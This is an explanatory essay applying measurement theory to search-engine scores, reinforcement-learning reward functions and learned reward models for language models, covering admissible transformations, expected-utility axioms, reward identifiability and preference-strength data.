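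Ernest Adams and colleagues had already proposed a better rule than Stevens's in 1965. They held that a statistic is appropriate or inappropriate only in relation to the statement someone uses it to support, and that this statement must be invariant. Marcus-Roberts and Roberts later made a similar point about significance tests. They held that whether a test is sound depends on the sampling and the statistical model, but that its hypothesis must be meaningful if the result is to describe the population and not an accident of the scale. Under this rule, Lord's statistician can average whatever is useful, but we can't conclude from the thermoscope's averages that store A is warmer.

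### Knowing more than the order

All of this assumes that we know which transformations are admissible. Larroulet Philippi doubts that the usual choice between "ordinal" and "interval" describes what researchers know. A researcher may know that the steps on a scale are unequal, but also that no step is three or more times as large as any other. The scale is then not an interval scale, but some of the renumberings that an ordinal scale allows are no longer credible.

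Such knowledge can settle a comparison. Suppose a third store gives the thermoscope readings 1, 4, 4 and 4, and a fourth store reads 2 all four times. Dominance fails, because the third store has the coldest reading. With *p* and *q* as before, the third store's mean temperature is higher by (3q − p)/4, which is positive whenever the lower step is less than three times the upper one. A researcher who knows that the steps meet this condition can conclude that the third store is warmer on average, even though the textbook rule for ordinal scales forbids that conclusion.

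Larroulet Philippi supports the point with a model of a researcher's degrees of belief. If the researcher is certain that all steps on the scale are equal, a difference in averages is fully reliable evidence about which group has more of the attribute. The rule for ordinal scales implies that the difference is no evidence at all, but for that to be true the researcher would have to be certain that the steps are wildly unequal. Such a strong belief hardly fits the idea that an ordinal scale gives only an order. A researcher who is merely unsure how unequal the steps are should treat the difference as weak evidence. Mohs hardness, the standard example of an ordinal scale, probably falls between the two extremes. Friedrich Mohs thought that its steps, apart from the last, were similar in size, and later measurements largely confirmed this.

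In a footnote, Larroulet Philippi mentions another way to model ignorance, which gives the ordinal rule a more sensible basis. The researcher can refuse to rule out any degree of inequality without being certain of one. Complete ignorance then does justify the prohibition. But researchers who know their instruments are seldom that ignorant, so most real scales would still fall between the two types.

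Rizza accepts that scientists may need such scales but denies that they have to go outside measurement theory to get them. One of Larroulet Philippi's examples is a scale whose admissible transformations are the increasing functions that never curve upwards. Rizza observes that this set contains the square root but not its inverse, squaring, so it isn't a group, unlike the sets of transformations for the standard scale types. Measurement theorists have already studied sets of this kind. In Rizza's view, scientists make the modelling choices and can use the theory to work out what follows from each one.

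If taking square roots turns one good scale into another, then squaring turns the second back into the first. A set of transformations that lacks inverses allows only one of these steps, so it can't describe a family of interchangeable scales. It describes what someone knows about one particular set of labels, for instance that equal steps in the labels never correspond to growing steps in the attribute. That is close to Larroulet Philippi's proposal, whose stated target is the textbook classification and not necessarily the mathematics. The two authors disagree more about what measurement theory is than about which conclusions a researcher may draw.

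### The quarrel over search scores

A recent dispute in information retrieval, the study of search engines, shows why these distinctions matter. To compare two search systems, researchers run both on the same queries, judge which returned documents are relevant, score each list of results, and average each system's scores. One common score, *reciprocal rank*, is 1 if the first relevant document is first in the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and 0 if no relevant document appears.

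Ferrante and colleagues argue that reciprocal rank and several other popular scores are not interval scales, so their averages can be misleading. In one example, system A puts the first relevant document in first place for one query and in fourth place for another, while system B puts it in second place both times. A has the better mean reciprocal rank (0.625 versus 0.5), but B has the better average position (2 versus 2.5). The same problem arose with the marks on the thermoscope.

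They propose to "intervalize" each score by listing all its possible values and spacing them evenly. For lists of three documents, the possible reciprocal ranks 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Applying this to several standard test collections changed an average of 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly.

Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, replies with an example about pay. A university has four grades of professor, who earn $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The grades are only ordered, so they have no average, but the average salary of ten professors is meaningful, and multiplying it by ten gives the payroll. Market research might find that users would pay one cent for a list with a relevant document at the top, half a cent if the first one is in second place, and so on. Reciprocal rank would then be a price, and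 its average would be the expected revenue per query. Spacing the scores evenly would lose this information, because it would imply that moving the first relevant document from position 99 to 100 reduces the list's value to a user as much as moving it from 1 to 2.

In their *Response to Moffat's Comment* (2022), Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr object that a good reason for the numbers is not the same as invariance. They also cite the solvability axiom to argue that an interval scale requires equally spaced values, and conclude that even the salaries have no legitimate mean. Moffat (2023), in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, answers that a ruler can measure objects of any length, wherever its marks are printed. By then the dispute had reached peer review. Senior reviewers for a 2023 conference received guidelines stating that reciprocal rank was hard to interpret as an interval scale.

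Moffat is right that the values on an interval scale can be any distance apart. A scale is an interval scale if its admissible transformations all have the form αx + β. The solvability axiom they cite requires that any smaller interval can be marked off inside a larger one from either end. It helps to prove that a scale exists, but things can violate it and still have well-defined values. For example, rods of 1, 2 and 4 units violate it, because marking off one unit from the top of the interval between 1 and 4 would require a 3-unit rod, yet each rod has a definite length. Similarly, salaries in dollars are still on the same scale if no professor earns $800. Intervalizing spaces the numbers evenly, but that is no evidence that users gain equally from each step.

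Ferrante and colleagues do establish that the choice of score matters a great deal in practice, and that knowing the order of the lists cannot justify that choice. Moffat's defence needs evidence about how much more useful one list is than another, but the market research in the example is imaginary. Moffat also cites real experiments, which asked people which of two result pages was better. Their answers test whether a score puts pages in the right order, but a single preference does not show how large the difference is. Researchers without such evidence can still take a modest precaution suggested by Stephen Robertson, who raised the issue of scales in this field earlier. They can check whether a conclusion stays the same when the scores are transformed in different ways.

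A second argument by Ferrante and colleagues doesn't depend on even spacing. *Precision* is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the system returned. When systems return lists of equal length for a single query, both scores are proportional to the number of relevant documents found, so they rank the systems identically. But after the scores were averaged over the queries in one standard collection, the two rankings differed, with a correlation of about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

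An invented example shows how this happens. Each system returns ten documents per query.

| | Relevant documents that exist | Found by system A | Found by system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Query 2 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Mean precision is 0.15 for A and 0.25 for B, but mean recall is 0.6 for A and 0.25 for B. Finding one more relevant document adds 1 to recall on the first query, which has one relevant document, and 0.1 on the second, which has ten. If the quantity of interest is documents found, recall's unit therefore differs between queries. Ferrante and colleagues compare this to averaging weights taken on planets with different gravity. Moffat replies that all the scores are numbers on the same line. That justifies averaging recall if the quantity of interest is the share of relevant documents found, because a share means the same thing for both queries. It doesn't justify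 averaging if recall is supposed to measure how much a user gains, since finding the only relevant document may not be worth as much as finding all ten.

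## Is a reward function a measurement scale?

A reward function assigns numbers to what happens, so we can ask what those numbers measure and which changes to them make no difference, just as we can for a length scale. In the vaccine store, a sensible reward function might be highest at 5 °C and lower at both −1 °C and 12 °C. Its numbers don't even put temperatures in order, so they don't measure temperature.

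Such a function could instead measure how good each temperature is, according to the designer. A state-based objective for the store therefore combines two scales. One, T, assigns a temperature to each state s, and the other, v, assigns a value to each temperature, so the reward is v(T(s)). The temperature scale represents thermal relations among physical things, while the value scale represents somebody's preferences. If we switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, we keep the reward the same by rewriting v so that 41 °F gets the value that 5 °C had. A badly placed probe makes only T wrong, and a designer who doesn't know that freezing ruins this vaccine makes only v wrong. This split is an inference from measurement theory, and the theorems about reward concern only the preferences.

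### Measuring preferences with gambles

A ranking of outcomes gives only an ordinal scale. If a designer prefers x to y and y to z, the ranking doesn't show whether y is better than an even chance of x or z. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives this as the reason to start from preferences among *lotteries*, which yield each outcome with a stated probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility rests on four axioms about such preferences.

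| Axiom | What it requires for any lotteries A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Completeness | A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which of them is better |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B |

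Independence is the least obvious of these. Bowling and colleagues explain it with two coins that have the same chance of heads. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads is.

A person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u that ranks lotteries as the person does and assigns each lottery the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Any other such function has the form αu + β, with α positive. The theorem therefore establishes both representation and uniqueness, and u is an interval scale.

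The proof builds the scale much as one marks off lengths with a unit rod. Suppose a batch of vaccine can end up good, weakened or useless, and let the utility u be 1 for a good batch and 0 for a useless one. By continuity, some gamble between good and useless is as good to the designer as a batch that is certain to be weakened. If that gamble has a 60% chance of a good batch, the utility of a weakened batch is 0.6. If u were instead 50 for a good batch and 10 for a useless one, a weakened batch would have utility 34, which is still 60% of the way from useless to good. Ratios of utility differences are therefore meaningful, as are ratios of temperature differences.

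Lotteries combine in the same way as mixed gases in temperature measurement, with probabilities in place of proportions. The continuity axiom plays the same role as the Archimedean axiom for rods, since it rules out an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking.

The axioms exclude some goals that people seem to have. Completeness rules out incomparable values, and Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who expresses every goal as a reward has therefore rejected incomparable and incommensurable goals. Psychologists have also found that people's choices often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from what someone does to pursue it. This reply protects the axioms as a standard for stating goals coherently, but it weakens the claim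 to measurement, which requires observable relations. If a designer's choices violate independence, no expected utility represents them.

The converse of the theorem also holds, so any assignment of utilities to outcomes generates preferences that satisfy the axioms. A reward function is therefore always a scale of *some* possible preferences, and its consistency is no evidence that they are the designer's. Suppose a designer awards 1 for delivering a safe batch, −5 for delivering a spoiled one and 0 for throwing a batch away. These numbers imply that delivering a batch with a one-in-six chance of being spoiled is exactly as good as throwing it away. If the designer would refuse to deliver at a risk of one in a hundred, the reward function does not measure their preferences.

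### From whole histories to single steps

In reinforcement learning, an outcome is a whole history of events, and the agent collects rewards along the way. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is the claim that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of such rewards. The four axioms come close to guaranteeing this. If preferences among lotteries over histories satisfy them, each history has a utility, and we can define the reward for the latest step as the change in utility from adding that step to the history. But as Bowling and colleagues point out, computing this reward can require remembering the entire history. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires another axiom.

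Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh propose *memorylessness*, under which the past never affects which of two futures is better. Let L be a lottery over futures, and let t·L be the same lottery with the step t placed in front of every future. Memorylessness means that placing t in front of all lotteries leaves their order unchanged. So u(t·L) and u(L) are two utility scales for the same preferences, and the uniqueness theorem allows them to differ only by a positive factor and a constant:

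u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L)

The constant r(t) is the reward for the step, and the factor m(t) multiplies everything that comes later. In measurement terms, r(t) and m(t) are the two parameters of an admissible transformation.

Utility is an ordinary sum of rewards only when every multiplier is 1, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh ensure with a stronger axiom, *additivity*. They also describe a still stronger condition for goals such as winning at chess, where the final position matters but, unlike in gymnastics, how the player reached it does not. Under this condition, the utility of a history is φ(s′) − φ(s), where φ gives the value of a state, s is the first state and s′ is the last.

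Bowling and colleagues also cover discounted rewards, using a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Suppose a fair coin will select one of two histories, and one of them must begin with an extra step t. When the discount γ(t) is 1, the axiom requires the designer to be indifferent to which history gets the extra step. Let one history be h and the other be empty, with utility 0. An even chance of t·h or the empty history is then as good as an even chance of t or h, so u(t·h) = u(t) + u(h), and rewards add up. For other discounts, the chances become 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ), and the same calculation gives u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where the reward r(t) is u(t). The five axioms are both necessary and sufficient for such a reward function, and the theorem has a formal version in the proof checker Lean.

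The axioms apply whether histories consist of world states and actions, as in Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's work, or observations and actions, as in that of Bowling and colleagues.

Some reasonable goals violate the extra axioms. Suppose a vaccine survives one warm day but not two, and the designer cares only whether it survives. After one cool day, the vaccine survives a final day of either kind, but after one warm day, it survives only if the final day is cool. If each day's reward depends only on that day's temperature, the first case requires equal rewards for cool and warm days, and the second requires unequal ones. A discount of zero after cool days would reconcile them, but it would also treat any number of later warm days as harmless. The usual remedy is to add history to the state, in this case a record of whether the vaccine has already had a warm day. Whether a goal has a per-step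 reward function can therefore depend on what the state includes.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) had already shown that a fixed discount is too restrictive. In its example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The low path has a utility of 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50, and the agent can jump down but never climb back up. Once routes that include jumps are also given utilities, no combination of per-path rewards and a fixed discount can reproduce them all. With a discount of 0.9, rewards that fit the best routes imply utilities of −30 and −20 for two of the paths, and rank those two in the wrong order. Pitis's seven axioms allow the discount to depend on the state and action, and even to exceed 1 at some steps. With a fixed discount, a reward function can still always make the right policy (rule for choosing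 actions) the best one, but it may rank inferior policies wrongly, which matters for an agent that never finds the best.

Pitis also questions whether histories are the right things to compare. To judge a history that risked a disaster but escaped it, someone has to assume how the agent would have behaved in the disaster. Pitis therefore compares complete plans, each with a starting state, but admits there is no obvious way to express preferences among them empirically, which a measurement theorist would consider a serious gap.

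### Why adding a constant can change behaviour

Adding a constant to the utility of every history doesn't change an agent's preferences, but adding a constant to the reward for every step can. Suppose an agent can finish in one step and earn 1, or continue for ten steps that earn 0 each. It should finish. If we add 1 to the reward for every step, finishing earns 2 and continuing earns 10, so it should continue. Any constant *c* above 1/9 has this effect, because finishing then earns 1 + *c* and continuing earns 10*c*. If every possible history had the same number of steps, the constant would add the same total to each and their order would stay the same.

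The theorem of Bowling and colleagues allows rewards to be rescaled only by multiplying them by a positive number, because adding a constant would move their natural zero. That zero exists because the reward for a step is the utility of that step minus the utility of the empty history. Given the theorem's axioms, a step that earns 0.8 is twice as great an improvement on nothing happening as a step that earns 0.4.

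### Which reward functions are interchangeable

In many problems, designers have more freedom than this. The best-known example is *potential shaping*. We give each state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*, where γ is a fixed discount. For instance, a controller could earn extra points as an overheated store cools towards the right range and lose them if the store warms up again. Over *n* steps, the discounted extra points cancel except at the ends:

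γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

With γ below 1 and a finite number of states, the first term approaches zero as the history gets longer. All histories that start in the same state therefore gain or lose the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant *c* to every reward is a special case of shaping, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) require the potential to be zero wherever a task ends, so the constant shift in the ten-step example does not count as shaping.

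Another transformation, *redistribution*, spreads the reward for an action differently over the states that can follow it, while keeping its expected value the same. In the vaccine store, the intended reward is 1 for safe vaccine and 0 for spoiled vaccine, so its expected value is 0.95 for cooling the store and 0.30 for chilling the probe. A perverse reward of 0 for safe vaccine, 19 for vaccine spoiled after cooling and 3/7 for vaccine spoiled after chilling has the same expected values, since 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 and 0.70 × 3/7 = 0.30. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward under both functions, even though one rewards only safe vaccine and the other only spoiled vaccine.

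The difference shows when the environment changes. If a better cooler raises the chance of safe vaccine to 0.99, the perverse reward for cooling falls to 0.01 × 19 = 0.19, and the controller chills the probe. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that redistribution of the true reward function in one environment can produce a function that gives any chosen expected rewards in a second environment, for every state and action whose consequences differ between the two. The result requires that the reward can depend on the state that follows an action.

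Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, but several reward functions fit the data however much of it there is, a problem called *partial identifiability*. How much about the reward function remains undetermined depends on the kind of evidence.

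| What we know about the preferences | Changes to the reward function that fit the same evidence |
|---|---|
| Which policies are best | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| How all policies rank | Positive scaling, potential shaping, redistribution |
| How all lotteries over complete histories from the starting states rank | Positive scaling, shaping with equal potential at every starting state, any change to steps that can never occur |
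| How all lotteries over finite histories rank, including the empty one | Positive scaling |

The last row is Bowling and colleagues' theorem, which holds only for preferences that satisfy their axioms. As with physical scales, observing more relations leaves fewer admissible transformations. Redistribution is no longer admissible in the third row because preferences among outcomes show whether the designer wants the vaccine safe or spoiled, which a ranking of policies in one environment doesn't show.

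Ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same result. Skalse and colleagues use this condition to test whether a kind of data is good enough for a given purpose, and it closely resembles the test for whether a statement is meaningful. "Cooling is the best action here" stays true under all the changes in the table's second row, but "This step earned a positive reward" does not, because shaping can turn a positive reward negative.

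Comparing two reward functions requires similar care. If one is a hundred times the other, their values are far apart, but they rank all policies identically. A reward function with tiny values is numerically close to its own negative, which ranks the policies in reverse. Skalse and Abate therefore remove the effects of shaping and redistribution and rescale both functions to a standard size before measuring the distance between them. The worst-case loss from optimising one function instead of the other is small if and only if this distance is small.

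The first two rows of the table assume that we know how the observed behaviour depends on the reward, for example that the person always acts optimally. Skalse and Abate think a perfectly accurate model of human behaviour is unattainable in practice, so real evidence leaves further uncertainty that the table omits.

### The Archimedean trap

All of these results use real numbers, which Alexander (2020) argues have the wrong structure for some tasks. *The Archimedean trap* starts with a set and a relation x ≪ y, meaning that x is "significantly less" than y. A function f *accurately measures* the set if, for some fixed r > 0, x ≪ y exactly when f(x) ≤ f(y) − r. The set is *Archimedean* if every infinite sequence x₀ ≪ x₁ ≪ x₂ ≪ … eventually significantly exceeds any given member of the set.

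Alexander gives the example of a robotic surgeon with an endless list of possible bad procedures, each significantly worse than the one before, but all significantly better than killing the patient. No function accurately measures how bad these outcomes are. If one did, each procedure's number would exceed the previous one's by at least some fixed amount r, so the numbers would eventually exceed the number for death by more than r. Some procedure would then count as significantly worse than death, which contradicts the assumption.

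The proof is correct, but its definition of accuracy requires more than a scale of preference does. We could give the procedures badness scores of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and give death a score of 2. These scores put every outcome in the right order and, with the signs reversed, are valid utilities. They fail Alexander's test only because the gaps between them shrink, so no single r works for every gap. Alexander does point out that shrinking gaps are a problem in practice, because even tiny measurement errors eventually exceed them.

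Continuity is a better test of whether death is "infinitely" bad. With the utilities just given, and 0 for no harm, the mildest procedure is as bad as a 25% chance of death. If death instead has a utility of −1,000,000, the equivalent risk is one in two million. Whatever real number we assign to death, the procedure is as bad as some chance of death. Someone who rejects every such equivalence violates continuity, and no real-valued expected utility represents their preferences. This problem can arise with only three outcomes (no harm, a minor injury and death), so it doesn't require an endless list of procedures, and such a list isn't enough to create it.

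Alexander anticipates the suggestion that a very large finite reward could stand in for an infinite one. In one environment, a red button always gives a reward of 1, and a blue button gives an infinite reward, but only on presses numbered by powers of 2 (the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and so on). If 1,000,000 replaces the infinite reward, the agent eventually has to press the blue button more than a million times to get the next reward, so it does better with the red button. An infinite reward would have been worth any wait. A designer could make the finite rewards grow to keep up, but Alexander objects that this amounts to writing the right answer into the reward, which is possible only in environments simple enough to understand completely.

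Alexander proposes two remedies. One is to train agents on preferences instead of numerical rewards, though this helps only if the method doesn't convert the preferences back into real numbers. The other is to use a number system with infinite and infinitesimal quantities. *Formal Laurent series* are fairly practical but too limited for some of Alexander's mathematical examples. *Hyperreal numbers* depend on a mathematical object that nobody can explicitly construct. Alexander thinks *surreal numbers*, which include both of the other systems, are the most promising, but hesitates to call them practical.

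Alexander also concludes that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not produce artificial general intelligence, because such an intelligence could attempt tasks with non-Archimedean rewards. That doesn't follow from the theorem, because an agent trained with real-valued rewards might still understand and attempt a task whose outcomes have no real-valued scale. The argument also needs the premise that a training reward must be able to express every task the agent can take on.

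### Putting safety first

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that if preferences satisfy the three axioms of expected utility other than continuity, each outcome has a list of utilities instead of a single one. The lists are ranked in *lexicographic* order, like words in a dictionary, so later entries matter only when all earlier ones tie. Laurent series are also compared one coefficient at a time, so the two approaches largely coincide for a case like the surgeon's.

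*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) applies Hausner's result to a single unsafe outcome. Its "Safety First" axiom makes any lottery with a positive chance of that outcome worse than any lottery without it. If A and B are safe outcomes and A is better, a lottery between A and the unsafe outcome is worse than B when the unsafe outcome has any positive chance, however small, and better than B only when that chance is zero. Continuity fails because no probability makes the lottery and B equally good.

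Two numbers per outcome are enough to represent these preferences. A safe outcome gets (0, v), where v is its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). Over a lottery, the first number averages to the negative of the probability of the unsafe outcome, so the agent minimises that probability and uses ordinary utility only to break ties. The admissible transformations are broader than on an interval scale. Besides rescaling and shifting both numbers, we can add any multiple of the first to the second, because the second matters only when the first numbers are equal. Comparing the second numbers of two lotteries with different risks is therefore meaningless.

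Shakerinava and colleagues show that, with suitable discounting, such problems still have a policy that needs neither memory nor randomness and is best from every starting state. So these familiar properties of reinforcement learning do not depend on continuity.

Ranked objectives are suitable only when the designer accepts no trade-offs, and Shakerinava and colleagues concede that such cases may be uncommon. A controller whose top priority is to avoid spoiled vaccine would spend its entire budget to reduce the risk from 5% to 4.9999%. Exact ties between estimated risks are rare, so the second objective would hardly ever affect a decision.

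A designer might prefer to cap the risk at, say, 1% and minimise costs below that limit, but this also violates independence. Suppose a costly plan carries no risk and a cheap plan carries a 2% risk. The cap rules out the cheap plan, so the costly one is better. But a coin toss between them has a risk of only 1%, which is within the cap, and costs less on average than the costly plan. Replacing the costly plan with the worse plan half the time is therefore an improvement, which independence forbids. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case for constrained objectives in general. Hausner's theorem also requires independence, so no expected utility can represent such a preference, whether as a single number or as a ranked list.

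## What may be done with the scores of a learned reward model?

Developers of language models show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They seldom ask people to choose among lotteries. They fit a reward model to many thousands of these answers, then use its scores to pick the best of several responses, train the language model, filter data and compare whole systems. These uses don't all require the scores to have the same properties.

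### From choices to scores

People who compare the same two responses don't always agree, so the usual model starts from odds. Suppose raters prefer response *a* to *b* with odds of 3 to 1, and *b* to *c* with odds of 2 to 1. The *Bradley–Terry model* assumes that odds multiply along such a chain, so raters should prefer *a* to *c* with odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. We choose one response as a reference and let v(a) be the odds that raters prefer *a* to it. The odds of *a* over *b* are then v(a)/v(b), which gives

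P(a preferred to b) = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b))

Let r(a) be the natural logarithm of v(a). Dividing the top and bottom by v(a) gives the usual form:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Response a has the score r(a), and the gap r(a) − r(b) is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose a over b. The odds of choosing a over c must then equal the odds of choosing a over b multiplied by the odds of choosing b over c. This multiplication rule is like an axiom about the lengths of rods in that researchers can test it, in this case by counting choices, and raters can violate it.

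Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the formula contains only differences between scores, so comparisons can reveal only those differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore calls a reward model a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device."

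### What the comparisons leave open

If every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, we can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any predicted choice. We could raise the scores of all answers to a medical question by 50 and lower the scores of all poems about autumn by 50, and the model would fit the data just as well. So a score of 3 for a poem and 2 for a medical answer doesn't show that the poem is the better response.

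Comparisons across prompts would remove this freedom. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that such comparisons are possible and can improve the quality of the data. Each comparison across two prompts removes at most one free constant, so a thousand prompts need at least 999 comparisons to share a common zero.

Bradley–Terry scores have a fixed unit, so we cannot rescale them as we can temperatures. A gap of 1 always means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring response. The gap therefore measures how consistently raters choose one response over the other. If hurried raters pick the better of two responses 73% of the time, the gap is 1. If careful raters with the same values pick it 95% of the time, the gap between the same two responses is 2.9.

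A 99% preference gives a gap of about 4.6 between the two responses' scores, the natural logarithm of 99, whatever the raters are choosing between. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives two cases in which almost everyone would make the same choice. In one, the worse response has an obvious spelling mistake, and in the other, it gives dangerous medical advice. The model assigns the same gap to both.

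Real data sets usually contain only one judgment of each pair, so they don't show how consistent people are. The reward model has to infer that from similar pairs. If it can fit every choice in the data, it can always make those choices more probable by widening all the gaps between scores, so the size of the scores depends partly on when training stops.

Nothing guarantees that a Bradley–Terry gap matches a utility gap measured with gambles, although both kinds of number go by the name of reward.

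### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum prove that this missing information can matter when a developer has preferences among whole language models and wants the best one available, but has data only on which response is better for each prompt. Any algorithm that uses only such data will fail to find the best model for some set of available models and some possible preference.

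The proof uses only two prompts and two models. One model answers the first prompt better, and the other answers the second better. Two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt but disagree on which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm selects the same model for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

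Whitfill and Slocum also prove that if preferences among models satisfy the four axioms of expected utility, the scores representing those preferences are unique up to one positive multiplier for all prompts and a separate additive constant for each prompt. Every model answers every prompt, so each constant adds the same amount to every model's total and doesn't change how the models compare. The developer therefore needs a common unit across prompts, but not a common zero.

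The problem arises because each comparison stays within one prompt, not because the data are ordinal, as they claim. The two developers in the proof agree even about all lotteries over responses to a single prompt, so such lotteries wouldn't distinguish them. A judgment that correcting one medical error matters more than correcting two typos is purely ordinal, but it does bear on the trade-off. Rankings of combinations can give two factors a shared unit, as in the example of the filled containers in conjoint measurement.

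Whitfill and Slocum's own remedy is to ask labelers the most they would pay to get the better of two responses to a prompt. They collected over 25,000 of these judgments from five labelers. One high value (6.34) was for replacing the spreadsheet error "#NAME?" with a real answer about data structures, and a low one (0.13) was for choosing between two acceptable explanations of "nuclear family". The labelers reported that stating an amount took only 6–10% longer than a plain comparison.

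They then trained language models with *direct preference optimisation*, which fits a model to comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained model's probabilities imply a score for each response, and in their version the gaps between these scores have to match the stated amounts. On new pairs, its squared error in predicting the amounts was 55.92% lower than that of the ordinary method. This shows that the amounts are not pure noise and that Bradley–Terry gaps are a poor substitute for them. The size of the improvement is less informative, because only their version was trained to predict amounts.

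Their other results test whether the amounts lead to better choices.

| Test | Comparisons only | Stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Selected the model that the labeler preferred (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| The same, where the two methods disagreed (48 cases) | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Favoured the better response in a new pair | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with pairs weighted by the stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
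| Favoured the better response when the difference was one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Favoured the better response when the difference was one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot answers | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first two rows are the most direct evidence, because labelers could state which of two models they preferred when the models differed on only three prompts. The rows on new pairs show effort shifting from style to substance with hardly any gain in overall accuracy, as expected if the amounts mainly affect what the model prioritises. Both win rates on Arena-Hard are very low. In a separate simulation, the method achieved a 50% higher average reward, but the same reward model supplied the exact gaps for training and scored the results.

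### Is money a good unit?

Whitfill and Slocum assume that value is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $5 to someone is five times as good as one worth $1. But if each further dollar is harder to give up, a person who would pay five times as much for an improvement values it more than five times as highly, and the amounts understate how bad the worst errors are. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) similarly warns that when the value of money is not linear, payments for switching from one option to another can rank cases wrongly, especially when the amounts are small.

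That work also raises a deeper problem, because its model assumes that people's tastes are fixed and that the payment they require to switch reflects how well they understood the choice. A labeler who doesn't notice that medical advice is dangerous will offer little to replace it, however much the error matters. Labelers also price answers to other people's questions, and the amount they would spend on a stranger's safety may differ from what the developer thinks that safety is worth.

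The data also has weaknesses. The payments were hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that this makes no major difference. Some labelers stated values relative to a reference improvement instead of in money, and the data set mixes the two. On a small set of shared examples, the labelers agreed about 67% of the time.

To make labelers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, citing the uniqueness theorem. The theorem allows one multiplier for all scores, but this procedure uses a different one for each labeler. No two labelers judged the same training examples, so if one labeler received the most dangerous errors, dividing by that labeler's larger standard deviation would make those errors look ordinary. The common unit is therefore rough, but the 48 disputed cases suggest it is much better than none.

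### Ranking gaps and grading responses

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz et al., 2025) infers the strength of preferences from response times, without asking people to report it. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, but some people are faster than others, so the method groups comparisons, for instance by rater, and sorts each group by response time. It then trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the scores of the two options when the choice was faster. The method assumes only that faster means stronger within a group, and it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when a group contains a single comparison.

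Difference measurement also produces an interval scale by ranking gaps. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under suitable assumptions, such rankings can determine utility up to a linear transformation. In simulations with known utilities, their method matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% of the data. Shuffling the response times removed this gain, so it depended on the information in them.

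If a group includes several prompts, the ranking also connects the units of their scores. But a rater may choose quickly because the difference is easy to see, rather than because it matters much. A rater can spot a typo in a second and need a minute to find a wrong dosage, so response times could rank the typo as the more important flaw. Asking raters whether a preference is "strong" or "weak" avoids this problem, and *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) recommends such labels because people find it hard to report numerical values.

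*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the reward model's single score for each response with a probability for every rating on a short ordered scale. The probability that one response beats another is the chance that a rating drawn for the first is higher than a rating drawn for the second. Renumbering the ratings without changing their order doesn't affect this probability, so training doesn't assume that the ratings are equally spaced. The distribution can also have two peaks when raters disagree. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the scores are continuous and follow a bell-like curve of fixed shape, the Gumbel distribution.

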